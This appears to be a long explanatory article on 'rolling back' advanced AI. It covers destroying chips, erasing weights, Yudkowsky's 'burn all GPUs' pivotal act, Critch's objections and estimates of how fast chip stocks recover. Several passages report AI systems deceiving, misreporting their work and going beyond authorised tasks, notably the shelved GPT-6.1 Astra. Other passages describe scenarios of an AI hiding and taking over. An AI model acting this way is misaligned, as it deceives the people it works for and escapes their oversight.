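# Rolling Back Advanced AI: Destroying Hardware, Erasing Models and the Knowledge That Remains

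## What going back to a world without advanced AI would mean

Rolling back advanced AI means removing AI capability that already exists, so that nobody can run a dangerous system or soon build another. The idea comes from debates about the risks of very capable AI, where it is considered a last resort. The question is whether people could return to something like the world before advanced AI if a dangerous system already existed, or if several developers were within months of building one. In some versions, governments would carry out the rollback. In others, the work would be done by an AI that its builders had aligned, meaning that it reliably did what they intended. The best-known version using an AI is the "burn all GPUs" example in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

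People who discuss such a step fear different things. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) name four dangers in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*: AI systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals, people who use AI to design biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, wars that arise from an AI arms race, and a small group that uses AI to seize lasting power. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to stop AI development.

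Developers set narrower thresholds of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose upper level for hacking ability is "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human involved, or plan and run a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first applied the rating on September 1, 2026, to its GPT-6 Astra model. Undoing dangerous AI is therefore a practical question for at least one kind of harm, though skilled hacking is different from the loss of human control that most rollback proposals address.

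### What a frontier AI system depends on

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a file of numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights. During training, software feeds the model text, code, images and practice problems, measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode what the model can do. Running the finished model, which is called inference, means loading the file onto chips and doing arithmetic with it. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. So anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips to load it can use the model's capabilities, even if they could never have trained it themselves.

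The hardware consists of AI chips and the factories, or fabs, that make them. AI chips, or GPUs, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used in training and inference, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. Fabs need rare machinery and very pure materials, and Barnett and colleagues put the number of fabs advanced enough to matter in the dozens. Hardware is hard to hide in bulk and slow to replace.

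Training data, weights and written methods are information, so eliminating them means destroying every copy. Anyone with one surviving copy of a weights file can make more. The training data is largely text and images that people made for other purposes, and copies exist all over the world. Developers supplement it with exercises and human ratings that they produce themselves. The written methods include research papers, program code and chip designs.

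People would also still know things about building AI. Economists and historians of technology separate explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, the skill that people and teams learn by practice and find hard to write down. A paper that describes a training method is explicit knowledge, while an engineer's sense of why a training run on thousands of chips has started to go wrong is mostly tacit.

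Barnett and colleagues compiled a catalogue of possible interventions that follows nearly the same list. It covers where chips are, how they are made, how their owners use them, the security of weights and algorithmic secrets, and research itself, including tracking where key researchers work. It has no entry for training data. Barnett and colleagues regard chips as the main point at which governments could intervene, and they warn that once powerful weights or important algorithmic ideas are public, stopping their use becomes very hard.

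### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

Because hardware and methods can partly stand in for each other, it helps to measure them together. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. To a first approximation it is the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to some reference year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

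effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, using the methods of the reference year, so that efficiency is 1 and effective compute is also 10²⁶. Someone then destroys nine tenths of the developer's chips. The remaining chips can perform only 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, so effective compute falls to 10²⁵. Researchers eventually find methods that reach the same capability with a fifth of the operations, which raises efficiency to 5 and effective compute on the same chips to 5 × 10²⁵. If the developer then trains for 200 days instead of 100, effective compute returns to 10²⁶, enough to train the dangerous model again. Destroying 90 per cent of the chips has delayed the model's return by the time it took methods to improve fivefold, plus 100 days of extra training.

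The numbers are invented, and the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast methods really improve. The formula also uses a single multiplier for every scale, although a method that helps greatly in a very large run may do little in a small one. It still shows why Barnett and colleagues treat unmonitored chips as a danger for as long as algorithmic research continues, because the same hardware can do more each year.

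### Four questions that define a rollback

Any proposal for a rollback has to answer four questions. What does it remove? How completely? For how long? And who keeps it removed?

A rollback has to remove enough of the ingredients of advanced AI that no one can build a dangerous system from what remains. It does not have to remove all of them, since a developer without chips cannot train a large model, however many papers and engineers it has.

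Some ingredients of advanced AI would have to be removed more completely than others. Destroying only some of the chips still helps, because each chip destroyed reduces the available compute. But erasing 99 out of 100 copies of a dangerous model's weights may achieve nothing, since whoever holds the last copy still has the whole model.

How long a rollback lasts depends on how fast people can replace what is missing. If they can rebuild several things at once, the one that takes longest determines when dangerous AI could return, unless better methods make it unnecessary. Re-emergence is the return of AI at or above the dangerous level, and any proposal should above all include an estimate of when it would happen. The timing matters even to someone who wants AI eventually, because the years gained could be used to make the next attempt safer.

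Governments, an international body or an AI system could be responsible for keeping the capability removed. If an aligned AI carries out the rollback and then stays on to watch for new projects, the world still has one advanced AI system, and the outcome depends on whether that system is as trustworthy as its builders believed.

### Pauses and collapses

A pause stops further training or research but leaves existing chips, models and knowledge in place. A small example is OpenAI's brief pause in the autumn of 2026, which left its finished models intact. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the company stopped training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

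Most published plans for stopping dangerous AI are pauses in this sense, and they depend on starting early. Barnett and colleagues put forward a Chip Production Moratorium, which would end the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide but would not remove chips already running. Its premise is that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they concede that the plan's value depends on how soon governments act.

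The same paper describes a second plan for a world that acts late. In the Last-minute Wake-up, leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. They then set up emergency monitoring of compute worldwide, which could include switching chips off altogether. This comes close to a rollback because it takes away capability that people already had, though its designers want to be able to reverse it once they know how to build AI safely. Limits on new training do not affect a dangerous model that already exists, so the rules must also cover inference and post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model to new tasks. Barnett and colleagues, who favour a halt, expect controls at that stage to be far more invasive than early ones and say they may not work at all.

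A rollback aims to remove dangerous AI while leaving medicine, industry and ordinary computing as they were. A general collapse of civilisation would also remove advanced AI, but with much else. A large nuclear war, for example, might destroy hospitals, ports and power grids along with data centres and fabs. After a rollback, someone would also guard against dangerous AI being rebuilt, whereas survivors of a collapse would be free to rebuild whatever they could. How selective a rollback can be depends partly on technology. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but not if advanced models have already spread widely or better methods allow dangerous AI to run on modest hardware.

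### A test case: GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent case shows why withholding a model differs from a rollback, although the two are easy to confuse. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

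OpenAI's decision to cancel a release scores close to zero on the four questions. Neither Rai nor Bloomberg reports that the company erased the weights, and it kept its chips, code and staff. A developer can still use a model it withholds from the public, and OpenAI has used later models internally before selling them. The cancellation withheld only public access, and OpenAI alone decided for how long.

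It did not last long for the product line. By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper related model that also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security reported. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls "our new frontier model". Customers waited somewhere between two and a half and seven weeks beyond the planned October launch for a new top model.

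The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In an internal OpenAI test built on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the outside firm Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae notes that no model solved the 15 hardest challenges in that evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra is still the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's framework, which rates the ability to help build better AI. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's safety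 document, which reports that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it describes its work.

The September decision still achieved its whole purpose, which was to keep a model with known faults away from the public. It also shows how much restraint a company can exercise without removing any capability from the world.

### Four ways of going back

Actual proposals for a rollback fall into four types, according to which ingredients they take away.

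| Way of going back | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Erase weights only | Trained models | Chips, fabs, data, written methods, skilled people |
| Destroy chips | The hardware that trains and runs models | Fabs, stored weights, data, written methods, skilled people |
| Destroy chips and factories | Existing hardware and the means of making more | Stored weights, data, written methods, skilled people |
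| Destroy chips and factories, and stop research | Hardware, the means of making it, and further progress in methods | Stored weights, data, and whatever people already know |

Erasing a model's weights leaves developers with the means to train it again, though they would have to pay for that training. Destroying chips leaves the weights intact, but nobody could run them at scale until fabs had made new chips. A proposal can combine the two, and would probably have to if it targeted a model already in circulation.

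Destroying the factories as well lengthens the wait for new hardware. Effective compute also depends on software, so stopping research keeps the few surviving chips from becoming more useful each year. Yudkowsky holds that restraint by the powerful only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. Barnett and colleagues write that stopping software progress would involve governments defining and banning particular lines of research, monitoring AI researchers' computers, and tracking where the most important researchers are and whom they work for.

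## The "burn all GPUs" thought experiment

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean one large action, done with an AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his stock example, "burn all GPUs", the developers of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people across most intellectual work, have it make swarms of microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. Yudkowsky says that he does not advocate this, and that it would be a poor choice even for someone who could do it. He uses the example to show how powerful an AI would have to be to protect the world from other AIs.

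### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky makes the case in four numbered points of *AGI Ruin*. He starts by arguing that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to do it too. After that, he expects weaker and weaker groups, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, to become able to build AGI. He concludes that humanity has to solve the problem before a deadline.

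Unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide, restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the deadline, because the others would keep catching up. In 2022 Yudkowsky saw little sign of restraint even among the leaders. He named Facebook AI Research, the lab of the company now called Meta, as a large group whose heads openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

Yudkowsky argues that building only a weak, harmless AI is not enough. A sponge is harmless too, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one group or a few have AGI, they must use it for something large enough to stop the rest. In 2021 he guessed that this period would last between three months and two years, and only if much else had gone well.

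Yudkowsky's argument ends with the claim that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other dangerous project. If people could already stop those projects, they would not have to wait for AI. If they cannot, it is because they face rivals of about their own ability who do not want to be stopped, so the AI would have to find and do things that its builders could not have worked out. An AI that capable is no longer safe because of its weakness. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the right properties and its operators maintain them. By contrast, using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter might be "cool", he writes, but it would not stop Facebook's laboratory.

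The reasoning does not separate a lack of technical means from a lack of agreement. Governments already have the means to close data centres, and the interventions that Barnett and colleagues catalogued need no advanced AI, but governments lack agreement to act. The claim that nothing weak would work therefore depends partly on a political judgement that persuasion and treaties will fail. Yudkowsky has since sought political action himself. In 2023 he publicly called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and to cap the computing power used in training at a level that falls as algorithms improve.

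Other critics question whether anyone needs to stop all the other projects at once. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others doubted that a pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to prevent unaligned ones. Another objection is that the argument assumes future technology will strongly favour attackers. If defenders could keep up, a second or fifth group with AGI would be a serious problem but not the end of the world, and societies could deal with it as they do with other dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky expects otherwise because he thinks a much smarter system would have an enormous advantage over any human defence. People who are less sure of this will also see less need for a pivotal act.

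### What the example is for

Yudkowsky chose the example knowing that people would object to it. He says that every sufficiently large act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss respectably, so he picked one that he can honestly say he opposes. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He points out that if nothing less than burning all GPUs were enough, it would be the correct answer and he could not say that he opposed it.

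Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had in mind an easier act than burning all GPUs, also outside the Overton window, but he did not name it. Readers can see that burning all GPUs would be extremely hard, but they cannot check that an easier act exists, or that it is only mildly easier. One commenter doubted that the disclaimer had ever reassured anyone, since it replaces an act of war with an unnamed act that is just as extreme. Another found it reassuring because it makes clear that the discussion is theoretical.

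The example can also be used to test alignment proposals. Yudkowsky complains that many clever proposals fail when someone asks how they would align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Either the system turns out to be too weak to do this, or it is powerful enough and the proposal no longer makes it easy to align. A method that keeps a chatbot polite may pass every check its developers run without showing how to align a system that powerful.

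### Why melting the chips once would not be enough

Under the working definition, a pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021 the term also covered catastrophes, such as a hostile AI taking over, but Yudkowsky then agreed to narrow it. Curing cancer does not qualify because it does not change the danger from AI. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case.

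Destroying hardware can fall short of this standard too. In an online discussion in late 2021, a participant suggested destroying every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old GPU farms could run AGI. He wrote that the world would be different as a result, but not obviously better off.

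In his view, melting all the GPU farms would count if combined with preventing anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend the development of AGI indefinitely "pending an unlock", instead of causing a brief and costly delay. One GPU is far too few for the largest training runs. An unlock would presumably be a later decision to let development restart, once people knew how to do it safely. The name "burn all GPUs" is a little misleading, because the prevention would have to continue long after the GPUs were burned, for as long as the ban lasted, whether or not the same AI kept enforcing it.

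Someone in the discussion thought Yudkowsky had set the bar too high. If AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. But the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Successful safety research might solve the problem in that time, but if researchers mostly improved algorithms, the world would face the same danger with better algorithms available to everyone.

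Participants also suggested that people might use other processors in place of GPUs or disguise new GPUs. The reply was that an actor able to melt the world's GPUs could also take further steps. That may be true, but each further step would add to the AI's task and to what its builders must get right.

### Aligning an AI to burn GPUs

Yudkowsky calls deploying machines to burn all GPUs "a huge alignment problem", larger than the one posed by the easiest pivotal act he can see. The machines would operate in the open air all over the Earth. They would have to distinguish GPUs from everything else they met and avoid harming people or vital infrastructure. The AI that designed them would already be working in a dangerous field at a dangerous level of ability, whatever its instructions.

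One commenter argued that an AI whose only goal was to minimise the number of GPUs would do best by wiping out all intelligent life, because people would keep making more. To prevent this, its builders would have to make it respect everything else they value, including things they had forgotten to mention. Another commenter asked why building an AI that destroys everything capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, "except humans, of course", should be so much easier than solving the general alignment problem. The joke refers to rough estimates that put the human brain at about that speed.

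Developers usually train an AI by letting it fail many times and correcting it. They could not train one to burn all GPUs this way, Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*, because people would notice a thousand failed attempts. The AI would have to learn good behaviour in safe conditions and keep to it in a situation unlike any it had met before, and a serious mistake on that first attempt might kill everyone.

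Developers who could manage all this might reasonably want to use the AI for something better than destroying property. In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the AI could make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous, because an AI would need to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail to solve alignment. He preferred to have it think about engineering tiny machines. He guessed that the first alignment method to work in practice would be about 98 per cent keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects that it did not need.

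Ngo answered that solving intellectual problems seems less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. He thought people could plausibly build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that the skills for solving problems and for achieving outcomes overlap too much to separate. He said that a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and its builders can at most try to make it refuse. He conceded that if an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could somehow save the world, that would immediately become the obvious line of research.

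Both men cited GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020. Ngo pointed out that it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence that even a simple design generalises across many subjects. Later models have weakened Ngo's example, since developers now sell them as agents, and GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised. But developers trained those models to act, so it remains unclear whether a more passive system could be equally capable. The disagreement matters for a rollback because an AI that excelled at engineering and was mediocre at everything else might carry it out with far less risk. In a later discussion, one participant hoped for such a system, while another expected that any AI able to design working nanomachines would already be far better than people at hacking.

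Another suggestion for a better pivotal act is to copy the minds of trustworthy people into computers and run them fast enough to think about the problem for a thousand subjective years. The usual reply is that AI more capable than people would arrive first, because a computer able to run a human mind could also run something smarter.

*AGI Ruin* sets a very low standard for how well aligned the AI must be. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that barely met this standard might be worth using once, in an emergency, but would be unfit to run anything afterwards. Its success at burning GPUs would not show that people could trust it with a larger role. Its owners could still take a larger role themselves, however. Yudkowsky noted that anyone who could safely aim such machines at GPUs could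 probably aim them at other things with little extra work, or demonstrate the ability and make threats.

### Whether a government would allow it

In the 2021 discussion, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or a coalition of them to back a small team with that ability. The participant predicted that without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AGI and force the team to use it for other goals.

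Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that he saw no realistic way for the world to get into this position, even if someone had solved the alignment problem. He could not imagine any of the big laboratories' owners or local governments knowingly going along with a pivotal act, though he expected them to keep making AI more powerful until it destroyed the world by accident. The least implausible route he could name was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

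The questioner doubted that a small country's backing would be enough. Major governments would be very tempted to take the AGI and its team, and Singapore would face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Someone suggested in reply that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it liked. But that would deter governments only once the machines existed, and a government that suspected what was coming could take over the laboratory earlier.

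The idea of such a takeover is now taken seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper suggests that the government may be able to do this under the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets it compel private companies to act. It also notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

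A state that took control before the AGI was finished would decide what to use it for, and might want to shut down every other project. A rollback would be more feasible in some respects because the state would have soldiers, diplomats and courts, which a company lacks. But it would also be much more dangerous, since other states could easily see the destruction of their chips as an act of war. The rollback would also leave one government with the world's only advanced AI, which is close to an outcome that supporters of a halt want to avoid. A commenter in another discussion concluded that any real pivotal act would require the AI team to become, in effect, a world government.

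### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he writes that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first laboratory with safe AGI to shut down all the others by force, and more who joked about it in ways that were hard to interpret. He counts even a nonviolent shutdown as forcible if it violates private property or the norms of public communication.

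Critch accepts two of their premises: that AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully, and that if other projects are free to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first laboratory must therefore stop them itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and who can then help bring in regulation.

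In the meantime, he argues, the intention to act alone makes the world less safe. A laboratory that plans to destroy its competitors' hardware has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards everyone else. These staff will find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and they will begin to distrust each other as the team grows. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down or prepare a defence.

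The plan will also become known, because employees move between companies. Other developers will then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety in case an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They will have a strong reason to reach AGI first and will take more risks to do so. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the laboratory's own chief executive would also have something to fear, because developers who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

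Critch wants humanity to have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely, but he opposes AGI developers planning to do it. He prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of a large change. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can shut down any infrastructure that appears to be running a rogue AI. He expects a change made in pieces to cause less alarm than a single actor's attempt to transform the world. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts, and he takes this as a reason for no single actor to try a strong one.

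Yudkowsky criticized the immune system idea in his reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary, and that proposals sound less scary when they are vague. His criticism of the example is fair, because a network that covered only willing countries could not stop a project in an unwilling one, and a network that covered every country would need some form of coercion. But coercion by many states that can check each other is different from coercion by one company. Critch also claimed only that a shared process would be safer and more practical than a lone act, and he acknowledged that it might fail.

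Much of the remaining dispute is about whether governments can act together. One commenter explained Yudkowsky's pessimism as resting partly on governments' record with easier bans. The commenter's example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses or other organisms new abilities, sometimes making them more dangerous. If governments cannot agree to stop that, the commenter reasoned, they are unlikely to stop a technology with far more money and military interest behind it. Another critic complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulties of getting all the major governments to act jointly. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the preparations for it, which would frighten other laboratories from the beginning.

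Later events have given Critch's side some support. A commenter who had responded to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* when it appeared conceded about a year later that the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but still did not expect a ban. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Critch had hoped that outsiders would do this, but the executives' reason for asking is very close to Yudkowsky's premise that a leader who holds back alone only lets the others catch up.

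### If AI improves gradually

So far the argument has assumed an AI far more capable than any human organisation. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later essay on the same problem, considers a slower takeoff, in which AI takes longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first AGIs could not then make machines that melt GPUs, so their owners would have to rely on more conventional means, such as sabotaging existing projects through software and then watching closely for new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to a nuclear conflict, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely than a company to go ahead, but the risk of nuclear war would then be higher.

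There are also physical reasons to expect slow progress. One engineering objection to Yudkowsky's example is that even a brilliant designer would need years of laboratory experiments to get self-replicating machines working.

The AI systems of late 2026 are far less capable than the thought experiment assumes, since no published test shows one designing and directing physical machines that could find and disable chips around the world. Even in hacking, where they have improved rapidly, no model solved the hardest of Irregular's challenges.

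Waiting for more powerful AI is also dangerous. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that, unless someone prevents it, more and more people will own AGIs that can improve themselves, until one owner tells an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. The first to attack would probably win. One commenter saw a contradiction in this, because the attacker's victory will not last unless the attacker can stop others from building rival AIs, and if that is possible, a pivotal act must have been feasible all along.

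The reply accepted that the same capabilities would serve either purpose, but raised a concern about who would use them. Ethical people tend to hesitate to take actions that risk mass destruction, while someone with selfish aims may order them readily. A pivotal act could therefore come late, after much more bloodshed, and from the worst of the available actors.

After these exchanges, the essay was revised to predict that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the attempt is risky. The hoped-for outcome is a joint act, in which those groups declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it through their AGIs with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. That would be closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a laboratory melting its competitors' chips, but it would require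 a handful of rivals to trust one another when each had reason to strike first.

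## Destroying or disabling the chips

If the world lost its AI chips, the length of any delay to dangerous AI would depend on how many chips there had been, how fast factories could make more, and which other processors people could use instead.

### The world's stock of AI chips

*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold about half of them, and its chips provided over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Google had shipped the second-largest number, mainly its TPU chips for its own data centres. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports.

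A new AI chip may do several times the work of an old one, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives totals in H100-equivalents as well as chip counts. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI developers relied on heavily in 2023 and 2024. Epoch converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can theoretically perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure. Epoch estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips can wait months for installation. These figures are rough, and most of Epoch's estimates have an upper bound about twice the lower one.

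The stock roughly tripled during 2025. The capacity that factories add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, though Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that fleet at 1.74 million.

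Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI calculates. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

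The rest is harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks sites using satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 its public map covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Governments presumably know more, but smugglers hide chips from them too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total. Destroying 90 per cent of every country's chips would also require finding many of these smuggled chips.

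### Switching chips off

A few companies own most AI chips, so most of the chips could be disabled without destroying any. The five largest owners are all American, and the US government could in principle order them to shut down most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Both would therefore lose most of their capacity under such an order.

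A shutdown would avoid the violence of a physical attack, but a later government could easily reverse it by letting the owners restart their machines. An attacker could also disable chips from outside, for example through a cyberattack, but defenders would repair the damage and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Burning a chip destroys it permanently, which is why Yudkowsky's example uses fire. However, factories keep making new chips.

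### Gaming cards, ordinary processors and phones

Taken literally, "burn all GPUs" would miss many of the most important chips. Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not. Nvidia provides about two thirds of AI computing capacity, so destroying only GPUs could leave nearly a third of it running. A sensible plan would have to define its targets by what the chips can do.

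Any such definition has to deal with the processors that Epoch leaves out of its totals, starting with gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, can perform about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If ten million cards like it survived, they would equal over 3 million H100s on paper, nearly twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The AI circuits in a recent expensive phone are about a fiftieth as fast as an H100, so matching 2 million H100s would take a hundred million such phones. Ordinary processors, or CPUs, can do the same arithmetic, but most are tens or hundreds of times slower at it than an AI chip.

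Scattered machines could do less than such sums suggest. Each chip in a large training run works on part of the job and has to constantly exchange results with the others. In a data centre, the chips do this over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Gaming cards also have far less memory than AI chips, so a large model has to be split across many more of them, which requires even more communication.

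Engineers have found ways to reduce the traffic. In one method, each site keeps its own copy of the model and adjusts the weights many times on its own share of the data before averaging its changes with those of the other sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion weights, on machines on three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/300 of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier. The machines were data-centre servers full of H100s, AI chips that a rollback would have destroyed. The project shows that a developer does not need to train a model in one enormous building, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer could manage without AI chips.

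Running a finished model is easier than training one. Hobbyists run small models on gaming cards, laptops and phones. A dangerous model could do harm even if it answered slowly, so the case for destroying consumer hardware would be stronger if the model's weights were already public.

Participants in the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's example pointed out that destroying a wider class of processors would delay advanced AI for longer but do more harm to everything else that runs on computers.

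Even the narrowest version would disrupt a great deal. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, and Google and Meta run search features, advertising and recommendations on their AI chips. But people managed without most of this a few years ago. If gaming cards were destroyed too, film studios, engineers and scientists would lose equipment they use for rendering and simulation. Destroying CPUs and phone processors would shut down banks, hospitals, power grids and telephone networks.

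Each further step therefore does more harm relative to its benefit. Destroying AI chips removes most of the capacity for training with the least harm to everyone else. Destroying all the world's processors would delay AI for much longer, partly because chip factories run on computers, but it would cause the collapse of civilisation that a rollback is supposed to avoid.

### How soon factories would replace the chips

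Suppose that the stock of AI chips grows by a factor *g* each year, and that an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it without touching the factories. If the stock was *S* before the attack, it would have been *S* × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The factories would have added the difference, *S* × (*g*ᵗ − 1). If they deliver those chips on schedule anyway, the stock *t* years after the attack is

*S* × (*g*ᵗ − *f*)

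It is back to its old size when *g*ᵗ equals 1 + *f*, which happens after

*t* = ln(1 + *f*) / ln(*g*) years

With *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 2.5, this gives 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. With *f* = 1, the formula gives ln(2) / ln(*g*), the time the stock takes to double, which is about nine months. Finding and destroying the final tenth of the chips would probably be the hardest part of the job, and it would gain only about three weeks.

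An attacker may care more about how far the world lags behind its old trend, which is −ln(1 − *f*/*g*ᵗ) / ln(*g*) years. The lag is 2.5 years immediately after the attack, since the surviving tenth is as large as the whole stock was 2.5 years earlier. It then shrinks quickly, because each year's new chips outnumber all earlier chips. The lag is about six months after one year, two months after two years, and a little over three weeks after three years.

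The result does not depend much on which growth rate one uses.

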